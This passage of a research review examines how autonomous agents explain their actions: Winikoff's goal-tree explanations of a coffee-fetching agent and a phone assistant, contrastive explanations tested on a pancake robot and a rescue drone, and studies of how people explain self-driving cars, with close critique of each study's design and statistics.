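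The sentence also omits the most natural answer to the question, which is that the kitchen machine needs a card. A listener who doesn't know this will not learn it from any of the six factors.

### Links and failed attempts

An earlier version of the algorithm could supply that answer. Winikoff and colleagues included a fourth kind of factor, the link, which explains an action by a later one that depends on it: "I needed a card in order to get coffee from the kitchen machine." The program reports a link between two actions if two things are true:

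- The later action's precondition cannot hold without the earlier action's postcondition.
- The later action can only happen after the earlier one.

Links can run through several steps and can also connect goals. They resemble the "next step" explanations in the firefighting and pancake studies, except that in a link the later step must depend on the earlier one, not just follow it.

The earlier version also explained what the agent did after a failure. Suppose Jo sets off for Ann's office, but Ann leaves for a meeting before Jo arrives. Getting a pod fails, and so does the whole plan for office coffee, because every step of a *seq* goal has to succeed. The failure passes up the tree until it reaches a choice, where the agent tries another option and goes to the shop. If asked why, it can reply that it had money, that it prefers good coffee to bad, and that it had tried and failed to get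 coffee from Ann's office.

This takes little computation. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree. Even an early, unoptimised version took less than a tenth of a second on trees of up to about 1,000 nodes. The tree in one real application had only 57 nodes.

### Explaining a preference

Someone told "I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" may still ask why. So that the agent can answer, Winikoff and colleagues label each option with its quality, cost and distance, and record how much each of these matters to the agent. The program compares the labels and uses the result to word the preference.

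If quality matters most, the agent can explain that it went to the shop because the coffee there is the best and quality is its main concern. If quality and price matter equally and the shop is close, it can say that the shop beats the alternatives on quality and distance. The agent can also go against its main concern, in which case it might explain that it chose the kitchen despite the poorer coffee because the kitchen was cheaper and closer.

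Labels like these are useful because preferences can change with circumstances. Someone who normally insists on good coffee may settle for kitchen coffee at the end of the month, when money is short. An owner told only that the robot "preferred the kitchen" might expect it to go there every time, but one told that it was saving money can predict when it will go back to the shop.

### The coffee survey

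In their first evaluation, Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They divided them into three groups and told each group about a different choice by Jo. Everyone ranked five explanations, which the researchers had written by hand. These are paraphrases of the ones for getting coffee from Ann's office:

| Content | Explanation |
|---|---|
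| Valuing and belief | It was the best coffee available, and I had no money. |
| General valuing | It was the best coffee available. |
| Specific valuing | It was better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. |
| Beliefs | I had no money, and Ann was in her room. |
| Goal and belief | I wanted coffee, and Ann was in her room. |

The explanation that combined a valuing with a belief and the one that gave a specific valuing did best overall. The general valuing came last in two of the three groups, but not in the group told that Jo had gone to the shop, where "the best coffee available" is a good reason.

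Two groups put the valuing with a belief ahead of the specific valuing, but the difference was not statistically significant in either group. This survey therefore gives little support to Winikoff and colleagues' conclusion that valuings alone are not enough.

People who heard about Ann's office ranked the specific valuing, "cheaper than the shop's", highest on average, even though the algorithm would never have produced it. The comparison was true, but it was not a reason for getting the coffee, because Jo had no money and could not have bought from the shop at any price. The algorithm would have given the lack of money as a belief instead.

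### The phone assistant

Winikoff and Sidorenko surveyed fewer people but analysed the answers in more depth. Their example was the phone assistant that buys a bus ticket without being asked. The assistant, SAM, has information on how its owner usually gets home: on foot, by bicycle if one is available, or by bus if there is money for the fare. The owner normally walks or cycles, so the ticket is a surprise, and the owner presses a button marked "please explain".

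The researchers recruited 74 people through lectures at a New Zealand business school, emails to students elsewhere and social media. Participants saw five explanations in random order. The longest contained all four kinds of factor:

- beliefs: no bicycle was available, but money was
- a valuing: the bus was quicker than walking, and SAM believed that speed mattered most to the owner
- a link: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the owner could take the bus
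- a desire: SAM wanted to let the owner catch the bus.

The other four explanations left out some of these. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that each explanation was believable (a human might give it), acceptable (it validly explained what SAM did) and comprehensible (they understood it). Then they ranked all five. The table shows which explanations did significantly better than others. Explanations with the same entry in a column did not differ significantly.

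| Explanation | Believable | Acceptable | Comprehensible | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | High | High | High | 1st |
| All four kinds | Low | High | High | Joint 2nd |
| Valuing only | High | Middle | High | Joint 2nd |
| Beliefs and desire | Low | Middle | Low | Joint 4th |
| Beliefs only | Low | Low | Low | Joint 4th |

Five explanations make ten pairs to compare, so the researchers used a strict significance threshold of 0.005. One result in the table, the difference in acceptability between all four kinds and a valuing alone, did not meet this threshold (p = 0.027).

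Survey respondents found the explanation that included everything acceptable and easy to understand but less believable. Believable meant sounding like a human, so the explanation probably seemed less believable because people leave out obvious reasons. For example, someone who has bought a friend a bus ticket is unlikely to add that you need a ticket to take the bus.

### How much each kind of reason adds

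To separate the effects of the four kinds of factor, Winikoff and Sidorenko used a model that treats a ranking as a series of choices: the favourite out of five, then the favourite out of the remaining four, and so on. It estimates how much adding each kind of factor changes the odds that people prefer an explanation:

| Factor added | Change in the odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Valuing | +1,002% | 11.0 |
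| Beliefs | +127% | 2.3 |
| Desire | +72% | 1.7 |
| Link | −69% | 0.3 |

The effect of adding a desire was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 but not at the stricter one, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of adding beliefs.

The figure for valuings, odds of 11 to 1, looks too high. The researchers also compared the five explanations as wholes, and from those estimates the odds of preferring beliefs with a valuing to beliefs alone are about 4.7 to 1. In the model, these two explanations differ only in the valuing, so both calculations should give the same answer. Odds of 11 to 1 would mean that people prefer the explanation with the valuing about 92 per cent of the time, and odds of 4.7 to 1 about 83 per cent. Valuings had the largest effect by either figure.

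The result for links is much less certain. Only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge this and don't recommend leaving links out. Their example was also a poor test, because everyone knows that a bus passenger needs a ticket. A link that gave people new information, such as that the coffee machine needs a staff card, might have been popular.

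Winikoff and Sidorenko also conclude that explanations limited to a single belief or desire, as in several earlier studies, are too short. The favourite explanation contained two kinds of factor, but one with only a valuing tied with the longest explanation and beat the one that combined beliefs with a desire. The content of an explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than how many kinds of factor it included, and neither the shortest nor the longest explanation was automatically better.

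### Why valuings did so well

People may like valuings in general, but the bus example also happens to need one. The owner expected to walk or cycle, so the question has two foils. The lack of a bicycle rules out cycling, but only the valuing, that the bus is quicker, explains why SAM didn't leave the owner to walk.

This accounts for most of the ranking. Beliefs alone explain why cycling was not chosen, a valuing alone explains why walking was not chosen, and the favourite explanation covers both. SAM's desire to let the owner catch the bus covers neither, which would explain why adding it to the beliefs made so little difference. A better test of valuings would include cases where all the alternatives were impossible. The algorithm would then produce no valuing, and a belief should be enough to explain the choice.

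Another advantage of SAM's valuing was that it included a guess that speed mattered most to the owner. An owner who walks for exercise would see where SAM had gone wrong and could correct it. The beliefs about bicycles and money would not reveal this mistake. It therefore makes sense for an agent that acts on someone's behalf to state whose preference it followed.

The study can't show whether valuings improve trust, because every participant saw all five explanations before answering a single question about trusting SAM. Their answers were moderately correlated with their general trust in technology (0.46, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Winikoff and Sidorenko say they measured general trust before introducing SAM, and infer that it influences trust in SAM without determining it. But their description of the survey puts the questions about general trust at the end, in which case seeing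 SAM could have influenced the answers.

### Are these the agent's real reasons?

The method's main strength, as with Harbers and colleagues' explanations, is that its reasons come from the tree the agent acts on. Davies and Esfandiari similarly argue that a BDI agent, unlike an opaque learned policy, has explicit alternatives at each decision, so an explanation can refer to them directly.

Even so, the rules can produce reasons that made no difference to the agent's choice. Suppose the agent would have gone to the shop whether or not Ann was in, because the shop has the best coffee. If Ann is out, the program still includes her absence in the explanation, because it lists every unavailable option. The statement is true, but a listener would infer that the agent would have gone to Ann's office had she been there. A programmer could catch such cases by changing the condition and running the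 tree again. If the agent makes the same choice, the program should leave the condition out.

Valuings are the kind of reason people liked best, but they are also the easiest to make up, because Winikoff's rule infers them from the choice itself. Whenever the agent did not take an available option, the program reports a preference without checking whether the agent had one. If the agent picks at random, or takes the first workable plan on its list, "I preferred kitchen coffee" is false.

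*AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, addresses this problem in a version for the Jason platform. Jason normally takes the first plan whose condition holds, so their program cites the earlier plans that were impossible. It reports a valuing only when it has separate information about the agent's preferences.

That version also works from a time-stamped record of the agent's beliefs, plans and actions instead of the general tree. The original method handles repeated actions poorly, because the reasons may differ each time. In the researchers' example, a cleaning robot goes from place to place, picking up any rubbish it finds. When asked why the robot picked something up at step 2, the program cites the rubbish that was there at that step. If some of the information is missing, the program gives fewer details rather than guessing.

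In this example, the output is still far from something an owner would want to hear. Even an excerpt contains eight factors, five of them goals, for picking up one piece of rubbish. The researchers also converted the robot's record into the program's format by hand, though they have built most of the software needed to automate this.

Every version of the method needs someone to write down the plan first, with its goals and conditions. To explain preferences faithfully, the programmer also has to record what the agent values and how it weighs those values, such as quality against cost. This is manageable for a coffee-fetching agent but much harder for a household robot with hundreds of tasks. Having a language model write the plans would save work, but Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues warn that it may make the agent's behaviour harder to trace, because such plans lack a stable structure. If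 an agent has no explicit plan, researchers have to model its observed behaviour and attribute goals and beliefs to it.

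## A pancake robot and a rescue drone: short answers, full answers and none

The coffee agent's explanation for fetching its own staff card had six factors, most of which nobody had asked about. Winikoff shortens such explanations by using the foil, which is F in the question "why did you do X instead of F?" Someone who asks this still wants to know why the agent did X, but needs only the reasons that distinguish X from F, so the agent can leave out the rest.

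### How the filter works

The program first finds the lowest goal in the tree that has both X and F beneath it. This is the choice at which the agent went one way and not the other. The program then drops three kinds of factor:

- *Shared goals.* Goals above both X and F, and the conditions attached to those goals, would have applied either way.
- *Preconditions of earlier actions.* Only the preconditions of X itself stay in. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. A person who asks about X implies that X was the first step that surprised them.
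- *Choices higher up.* An unavailable option or a preference stays in only if it concerns the choice between X and F, or a later choice on the way to X.

If someone asks the coffee agent why it got its own card instead of a colleague's, the explanation leaves out every factor above the goal of getting a card, because both actions serve that goal. The next table compares this explanation with the answer to a question about going to the shop, which follows from the same rules.

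| Factor in the full explanation | "Instead of a colleague's card?" | "Instead of going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|
| I had my own card. | Kept | Kept |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's. | Kept | Kept |
| I wanted kitchen coffee. | Dropped | Kept |
| A staff card was available. | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office. | Dropped | Kept |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | Dropped | Kept |

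The filter cuts the explanation to two factors for the first question but removes nothing for the second. The choice between the kitchen and the shop is at the top of the tree, so no factor comes from above it. The program also keeps factors about options the listener didn't mention, such as Ann's office. The filter works best when the foil is a close alternative to the action.

### When the user doesn't name a foil

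If the question names no foil, the program works out an answer for every valid foil and merges the answers:

```
answer(X, unstated foil) = answer(X, F1) ∪ answer(X, F2) ∪ ...
```

A factor drops out only if the filter would remove it for every foil. An action is a valid foil if it and X lie below the same choice and each could come first on its own side of that choice.

The coffee agent's choice to get its own card has three valid foils: getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The answer to why it didn't go to the shop keeps all six factors, so the merged answer does too and is no shorter than the full explanation. Going to the kitchen always comes after getting a card, so it has no valid foils, and the rule taken literally returns an empty explanation. A working program would have to give the full explanation instead.

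Winikoff recommends having the user state the foil. The program could make that easier by offering the valid foils as a short list: "Did you expect me to borrow a card, visit Ann or go to the shop?"

### A thousand random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random goal trees. Each had at least 20 nodes on up to five levels, with two to five branches under each goal, roughly like the pancake tree that Broekens and colleagues used. For every action and every valid foil, the program counted the factors in both explanations.

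The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations exceeded about ten factors, so the difference in length increased as full explanations got longer. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

The random trees probably exaggerate the saving. In the published code, their actions have preconditions but no postconditions, so an earlier step never satisfies a later step's precondition. Unlike in the coffee tree, the full explanation therefore includes a precondition from every step. The count also covers only questions with a named foil, and merging the answers for several foils would save less.

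### Six scenarios

Winikoff then tested the explanations on 161 people recruited through Prolific, but dropped 30 who failed at least one attention check and another 27 who gave inconsistent answers to the short and long questions about trust. That left 104. Dropping people because of their trust answers is a little risky in a study of trust, but the three groups still ended up with about 35 people each.

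All participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group received full explanations, one received contrastive explanations and one received none. Software had selected the factors in the explanations, and Winikoff put them into English by hand. At the end, all three groups saw the full and contrastive explanations for every scenario and rated their preference on a five-point scale. The table paraphrases the explanations.

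| Action | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard. | I hadn't collected the ingredients or everything else I needed, I wanted to do so, I wanted to make pancakes, and the ingredients were at home. | The ingredients were at home. | Contrastive |
| The robot mixes by hand. | I wanted to make the mix, I wanted to make pancakes, and I had no mixer. | I had no mixer. | Contrastive |
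| The robot flips a pancake with a spatula. | The first side was ready, I wanted to cook and make pancakes, and I had a spatula. | I had a spatula. | Full |
| The drone, low on charge, heads for a charging station. | My battery was low, I wasn't at the station, I had no new requests, and my goal was to support the rescue. | I did this instead of charging because I wasn't at the station. | Full |
| The drone hands supplies to a rescuer. | I was with the rescuer, holding supplies I hadn't delivered. My battery wasn't low, I had no new requests, my task was to guide the rescuer, and my goal was to support the rescue. | I did this instead of going to the depot because I was with the rescuer, holding supplies I hadn't delivered. | Neither |
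| The drone heads for the depot. | I had no supplies, hadn't delivered them and wasn't at the depot. My battery wasn't low, I had no new requests, my task was to guide the rescuer, and my goal was to support the rescue. | I had no supplies and wasn't at the depot. | Neither |

The preferences in the first four scenarios were clear (p < 0.004 for each). Opinion on the last scenario split into two camps.

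### A foil nobody had in mind

The information the filter removed largely explains these preferences. For the first two actions, it removed goals that anyone could guess. For the flipped pancake, it removed the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff points out that the foil for this action was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which participants may never have considered. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready.

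The charging station seems to be a similar case. The drone had just agreed to guide a rescuer, so people would naturally ask why it flew to the station instead, and the answer is that its battery was low. But the explanation used charging as the foil, a comparison people would be unlikely to ask about. A low battery is a reason both to fly to the station and to charge, so the filter removed it from the explanation.

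Only two of the six contrastive explanations stated their foil. In the other four, participants saw a short reason and had to guess which alternative it was meant to rule out.

The full explanations for the last two actions also contain a mistake. They give the drone's task as guiding the rescuer, but it had agreed to deliver supplies. Participants still showed no clear preference for the contrastive explanations, which leave out the mistake. Perhaps many didn't notice it.

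### More trust, but no better rating

People who received contrastive explanations trusted both the robot and the drone more than people who received full ones. Median trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.042). The robot result is better evidence, because two of the drone's full explanations gave the wrong task, which may have lowered trust in it.

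The two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of the explanations or whether the level of detail was right. The contrastive group felt it understood the decision better in only one scenario, mixing by hand. In the first two scenarios, it was more confident that the robot had done what it should. Winikoff tested each of these measures six times and does not report correcting for the repeated tests. With a standard correction, only the confidence result for the first scenario would remain significant.

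The study also repeated the questions about trust in technology from Winikoff and Sidorenko's earlier survey, this time clearly placing them before the systems were introduced. General trust in technology correlated with trust in the robot (0.52) and in the drone (0.38). Some of what looks like a response to an explanation is therefore trust that people already had.

### No explanation did as well

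Winikoff expected both short and full explanations to produce more trust than none, but neither did so significantly. The group without explanations had median trust scores of 3.33 and 3.5, nominally higher than the group with full explanations. One passage in the paper gives the full-explanation medians as 3.0 for the robot and 3.17 for the drone, and another swaps them. The groups rank in the same order either way, with full explanations lowest.

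In two scenarios, the flipped pancake and the charging station, the group given full explanations was also significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than the group given none (p = 0.010 and 0.012). These are the same two scenarios in which participants preferred the full explanation.

Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust, and compares the result with the diabetes robot, whose suggestions children followed less often when it explained them. However, length doesn't explain the pattern well. The full explanations for the pancake and the charging station contained four factors each. Those for delivering supplies and flying to the depot contained seven, yet confidence did not drop significantly in those two cases.

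Another possibility is that the explanations added little. Everyone already knew from the scenario descriptions that the robot had no mixer, that the pancake was ready or that the battery was low, so even the group without explanations knew most of the reasons. For the others, hearing a robot justify an obviously sensible action may have raised doubts. In a fairer test, the explanation would include information that participants lacked, as it did in the firefighting study when the firefighter believed that someone was upstairs.

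Other studies have found that explanations raise trust slightly. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust. They call this moderate, but it means explainability accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. If the effect in Winikoff's study were that size, the study, with groups of 35, would have had at most a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. Its failure to find a significant benefit is therefore weak evidence that explanations had no benefit.

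In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people used a system that suggests which settings to try next in a task. They trusted it more with an explanation than without one, whether the explanation was a picture, rules or ordinary language. Each group used the system both with and without an explanation, so people could see what the explanation added, whereas Winikoff's participants had nothing to compare theirs with until the end.

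### Is the problem length or content?

A study of a different kind of system suggests that people object to certain contents more than to length. Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, worked with a program that draws logical conclusions, for example that a ship is fishing illegally. Its full reasoning is very long, so they wrote three rules for shortening it:

- Remove restatements, such as "the forecast is for snow, so snow is forecast".
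- Remove the general rules that connect the facts to the conclusion, such as the definition of illegal fishing.
- Remove background knowledge.

The researchers showed pairs of explanations side by side to 123 people, and analysed the responses of 111 of them, and to five people with a background in defence. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 and usually rated the longer one higher. For example, explanations with the general rules and background knowledge averaged 6.4 for completeness, compared with 4.9 for those without. One of the defence experts valued the definition of illegal fishing because a ship can meet it without any fish being involved.

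Restatements were the exception. Adding them raised the average rating for completeness from 5.4 to 5.9, while satisfaction fell from 5.6 to 5.1, a drop that was not significant. About two thirds of participants said the longer version contained no extra helpful information, and people also saw no point in being told that 35 degrees is more than 25.

Winikoff's results fit this pattern. People preferred the short explanation for opening the cupboard, because the full one is mostly repetition, but they preferred the full explanation for flipping the pancake, which contains a fact that matters. Blom and colleagues also found that people liked the rules that connect facts to a conclusion, which may be what both of Winikoff's versions lack. For example, neither version of the coffee agent's explanation includes the rule that the kitchen machine needs a card.

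Blom and colleagues acknowledge that they measured which explanations people liked, not whether the explanations helped them make decisions. A long explanation can help people who don't enjoy it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), 115 people tried to work out the priorities of simulated cars, such as speed or changing lanes. Some saw a video of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action, and others saw a chart of how much each priority had contributed to its choice. People who saw both got 64 per cent of the answers right, compared with 45 per cent for the chart, 42 per cent for the video and 31 per cent for neither. In a second experiment, 49 people tried the chart, the video and the combination. They again did best with the combination, but 26 ranked it last.

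Longer explanations slow people down, and this effect is more predictable. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small screens. Explanations that were always visible raised trust but slowed people down, though structured ones slowed them less than unstructured text.

### Does a better foil help people learn?

Winikoff's explanation for the mixed preferences is that some foils didn't match what people expected. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the foil. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran one with 628 people in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people, such as a retired woman who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility. A simulated AI recommended pilates for her, and a contrastive explanation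 compared this with resistance training, which "many people" would choose.

The researchers trained a model on laypeople's earlier choices to predict a likely foil. Other groups saw a random foil, had their own answer used as the foil, saw a one-sided explanation that listed everything in favour of the recommendation, or worked without AI. Everyone then took a test without help:

| Support during practice | Correct answers in the later test |
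|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrastive, participant's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Only the predicted foil led to significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation (p = 0.02). Its advantage over a random foil was not quite significant (p = 0.09), so there is only weak evidence that the choice of foil matters. The researchers note that even a random exercise was often a reasonable option, which weakened the contrast between the two foils.

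Using people's own answers as the foil worked no better than using a prediction, although their own answers should have been the perfect foil. It also made people feel less competent and less free to choose, probably because the AI criticised an answer they had just given. This complicates Winikoff's advice to have users state the foil. An owner who asks "why not the brush?" unprompted hasn't been made to commit to an answer first, so a robot should invite a foil without insisting on one.

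How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt.

### When the system is wrong

The robot and the drone behaved sensibly in all six scenarios, so higher trust was appropriate. But the study can't show whether either kind of explanation would help someone notice a fault. An explanation that raised trust regardless of how the agent behaved would have done just as well in these scenarios.

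Contrastive explanations could even make some faults harder to notice, because they leave out whatever X and F have in common, and the fault may lie there. If a faulty camera leads the robot to flip a pancake that is still raw, the full explanation includes the robot's belief that the first side was ready, which its owner can see is false. The contrastive explanation mentions only the spatula. Similarly, a drone with a broken battery gauge would fly off to charge and explain only that it wasn't at the charging station.

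In the exercise experiment, the AI recommended the wrong exercise in 4 of 14 tasks. On those tasks, people with AI support chose correctly 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone. People followed the wrong advice 58 per cent of the time, whether they saw contrastive explanations with a predicted foil or one-sided explanations. Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so the comparison made bad advice look good. A foil that was better than the recommendation might have exposed the mistake.

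Explanations can also persuade people whether or not the system is right. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), written explanations convinced people with no experience of AI, but led to as much unwarranted trust as warranted trust.

Even explanations designed for diagnosing failures don't always help. *ACTER* (2024) describes a test in which 60 people learned from examples of an agent crashing. Some saw only which earlier action had mattered, while others also saw what the agent could have done instead. When they then had to work out how to prevent new crashes, those who had seen the fuller explanations did no better.

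A version of Winikoff's study could borrow its design from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). In that paper's study, participants watched a normal agent and a flawed one play the video game Space Invaders, with and without explanations, and had to identify the flawed one. The same test with two pancake robots, one of which misjudges when a pancake is ready, would show whether people can still find the fault after the filter has shortened the explanation.

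## Self-driving cars: purposes, mechanisms and alternatives

Explanations that cite goals and beliefs best suit listeners who already think of machines in those terms. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle looked for evidence that people think this way in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019). Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite that study among the evidence that people spontaneously explain robots with the same tools they use for humans. People can also explain a robot's behaviour, unlike a human's, by its programming, and de Graaf and Malle proposed a category for such explanations.

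In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) used that category when they asked 180 people in the UK what explanations they would expect from a household robot. Each person saw a picture of one of three robots and explained ten chores. Mental terms made up 64 per cent of explanations for the least human-looking robot, 72 per cent for Nao and 74 per cent for the very lifelike Nadine. Most of the rest cited programming, a user's instructions, sensors or a regular routine. Only four of the 1,888 coded elements mentioned feelings, and only two mentioned a choice between alternatives.

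These percentages depend on generous coding. "The fridge was empty" counted as mental because the robot must have perceived it, although the sentence doesn't mention a mind. "It was a regular meal time" counted as non-mental, but almost the same sentence counted as a belief explanation in the earlier household survey.

### One car, four prompts

Self-driving cars are a harder case, because several road users affect what the car does and an onlooker can't see how it decides. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation for the cars' behavior. A purpose-based explanation says what an action was for. This category includes explanations that cite a goal, but also statements such as "traffic lights are there to prevent accidents". A mechanistic explanation cites the mechanism behind the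 action, and a counterfactual explanation says what would have changed the outcome.

The researchers made 14 animated scenarios, each lasting 5 to 15 seconds and showing a blue car from above. In one, a building hides a crossing round a corner. The car slows down before turning right, then detects pedestrians at the crossing and stops.

Fifty-four people in the USA each watched seven scenarios, learned where the car was heading and responded to four prompts about each one. For each prompt, the table gives a paraphrase, an excerpt from one response about the hidden-crossing scenario, and the average quality rating that the full response later received.

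| Prompt | What it asked for | Part of a response | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | What the car did | "The blue car drove to the corner and turned right." | Not rated |
| Purpose | Why it took these actions over others to reach its goal | "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" | 4.8 |
| Mechanistic | How the scenario influenced it to take these actions | "influenced by the two pedestrians waiting to cross" | 4.8 |
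| Counterfactual | Changes to the scenario that would make it act differently | "If there were no pedestrians, then the car could have just immediately sped up" | 4.3 |

People often mentioned purposes without being asked. The researchers searched the 361 descriptive responses for phrases such as "in order to" and "wait to", and found them in 38 per cent.

Another 382 people rated the other 986 responses. Each rater watched one scenario and judged 13 responses to it, and every response received five to seven ratings. Raters scored how much each response addressed the car's goals, the actions of other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also rated how detailed, complete and satisfying it was, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a single quality score. Raters separately answered whether the explanation let them judge when to trust the car and when not to.

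### Purposes and mechanisms came out level

The first hypothesis was that explanations written for the purpose prompt would score higher than counterfactual ones, and they did. In a regression that allowed for differences between scenarios, explanations and raters, the purpose prompt raised quality by 0.09 compared with the counterfactual prompt (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), and the mechanistic prompt raised it by 0.10 (0.05 to 0.14). Both effects are small, whether the units are points on the scale or standard deviations. On the trust question, both advantages were only 0.04, and the interval for the purpose prompt included zero.

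The comparison of prompts therefore gives no reason to prefer purposes to mechanisms. The case for purposes depends on the second hypothesis, that people would like an explanation more if they thought it contained more about the car's goals. To test this, the researchers removed one feature at a time from a model that predicted the ratings, then checked how well the model still fitted. Lower scores in the next table mean a better fit, so the highest score in each column marks the feature whose removal worsened the fit most.

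| Feature removed | Fit for quality | Fit for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 14,262 | 14,712 |
| Road layout and traffic laws | 14,139 | 14,633 |
| Actions of other road users | 14,108 | 14,577 |

Purpose was the best predictor of both ratings, even for explanations that people had written in response to the other prompts. The two findings are compatible because 73 per cent of explanations contained at least two kinds of content. A response to the mechanistic prompt could therefore easily include a purpose.

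The third hypothesis was that explanations citing purposes would satisfy people less when the driver was a machine. Half the writers read about a "self-driving car" and half about a "car". The label made no significant difference to how good raters thought the explanations were (p = 0.44) or how much they thought the explanations referred to purposes (p = 0.40). For both outcomes, the data were about 50 times more likely under a model that ignored the label than under one that included it.

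Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like purposes equally in explanations of human drivers and autonomous cars, but nobody in the experiment rated explanations of a human driver. Only the people who wrote the explanations saw different labels, and every rater was asked about a self-driving car. The result shows that people write similar explanations under both labels, which agrees with de Graaf and Malle's evidence. However, some writers who read only "car" may not have pictured a human driver.

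### Two kinds of counterfactual

Counterfactuals did better than mechanistic explanations in earlier experiments on simpler decisions, such as whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the difference lies partly in the form of the counterfactual. When a car stops for pedestrians, there are two obvious ones:

- "If there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped."
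- "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians."

The first describes what the car would have done if the cause had been different. It identifies the pedestrians as the trigger but doesn't give the car's purpose in stopping. The sentence would be true whether the car stopped to protect them, to obey the law or to avoid damaging its bumper.

The second explanation describes what would have happened if the car had acted differently. A listener can infer why the car stopped from the outcome it avoided, but only if that outcome mattered to the decision. "If the car had not stopped, the driver behind would have got home sooner" is also true, but it doesn't explain why the car stopped. A driving program that compares the predicted results of its options could use that comparison to select the right consequence.

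The counterfactual prompt asked for the first form. If people disliked counterfactuals because they didn't convey a purpose, the second form should rate higher. The paper's examples from the hidden crossing don't support this. The best-rated counterfactual, at 4.3, used the first form and imagined the scene without pedestrians. Two others used the second form and imagined the car driving on and possibly causing an accident, and they scored 3.0 and 2.1. Three examples are too few to settle this, but the researchers have published all the explanations and ratings, so someone could sort the counterfactuals by form and compare them.

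### An uneven comparison

The wording of the prompts put counterfactuals at a disadvantage. The purpose and mechanistic prompts both began with "Explain", while the counterfactual prompt was to describe changes to the scenario. Someone could follow that instruction by answering "remove the pedestrians", which explains little, but raters judged each response on how well it explained "why the self-driving car behaved as it did". A fairer prompt would have been to explain the car's behaviour by saying what would otherwise have happened.

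The writers also knew the car's destination, but the raters did not, so an explanation that mentioned it could tell raters something they couldn't see in the video. Raters may have valued this information rather than purposes in general, much as newcomers to firefighting preferred explanations that cited beliefs they could not have guessed.

Length doesn't explain the result. Counterfactual explanations scored lowest even though they were the longest on average and longer explanations generally scored higher.

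The link between purpose and quality has a different weakness. The same people judged both, so a rater who liked an explanation may have given it high marks for everything. This can't fully explain the link, since the same raters also judged the other features, which predicted quality less well. But "goals, desires or intentions" is vaguer than a mention of traffic laws, so a good overall impression may affect its score more. Each explanation had at least five raters, so researchers could test for this by using some raters' purpose scores to predict other raters' quality scores.

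A bigger limitation for designers is that onlookers inferred these purposes from an animation, rather than a driving system producing them. "To keep the pedestrians safe" is a plausible reason for stopping, but a real car might have stopped because its software mistook a shadow for an obstacle. The experiment measured how good explanations seemed, not whether they were faithful or helped anyone predict the car. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that the question about prediction remains open. They also note that people know a lot about driving and may want other explanations in less familiar areas, such as managing a warehouse.

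### Testing a goal against behaviour

Many driving systems learn from data and contain no goal tree from which a program could read a purpose. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, offer a way to check whether a proposed goal at least fits what such an agent does. They build a policy graph, which is a map of the agent's observed behaviour:

1. Watch the agent many times and describe each situation with simple facts, such as "the battery is low" and "the charger is nearby".
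2. Count how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and which situation follows.
3. Propose a goal by naming an action and the situations in which it would achieve the goal. To charge, for example, the robot must dock when its battery is low and it is beside the charger.
4. For every situation, calculate the probability that the agent will go on to achieve the goal. The researchers call this the agent's intention.

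The calculation adds up the chances of all the routes to the goal:

```
intention(s) = sum over routes from s of
               P(route) × P(goal action at the end of the route)
```

Suppose a cleaning robot in the hall has a low battery. When observed in this situation, it went to the charger 80 per cent of the time, and docked on 90 per cent of those occasions. If it never charged in any other way, its intention to charge is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 in the hall and 0.9 at the charger. When someone asks why it went to the charger, the program can answer "to charge", because going there raised the intention from 0.72 to 0.9. The program can also answer "how?" by listing the steps most likely to lead to the goal. In Malle's theory, as Miller describes it, people explain how an action achieved its outcome by citing enabling factors rather than reasons.

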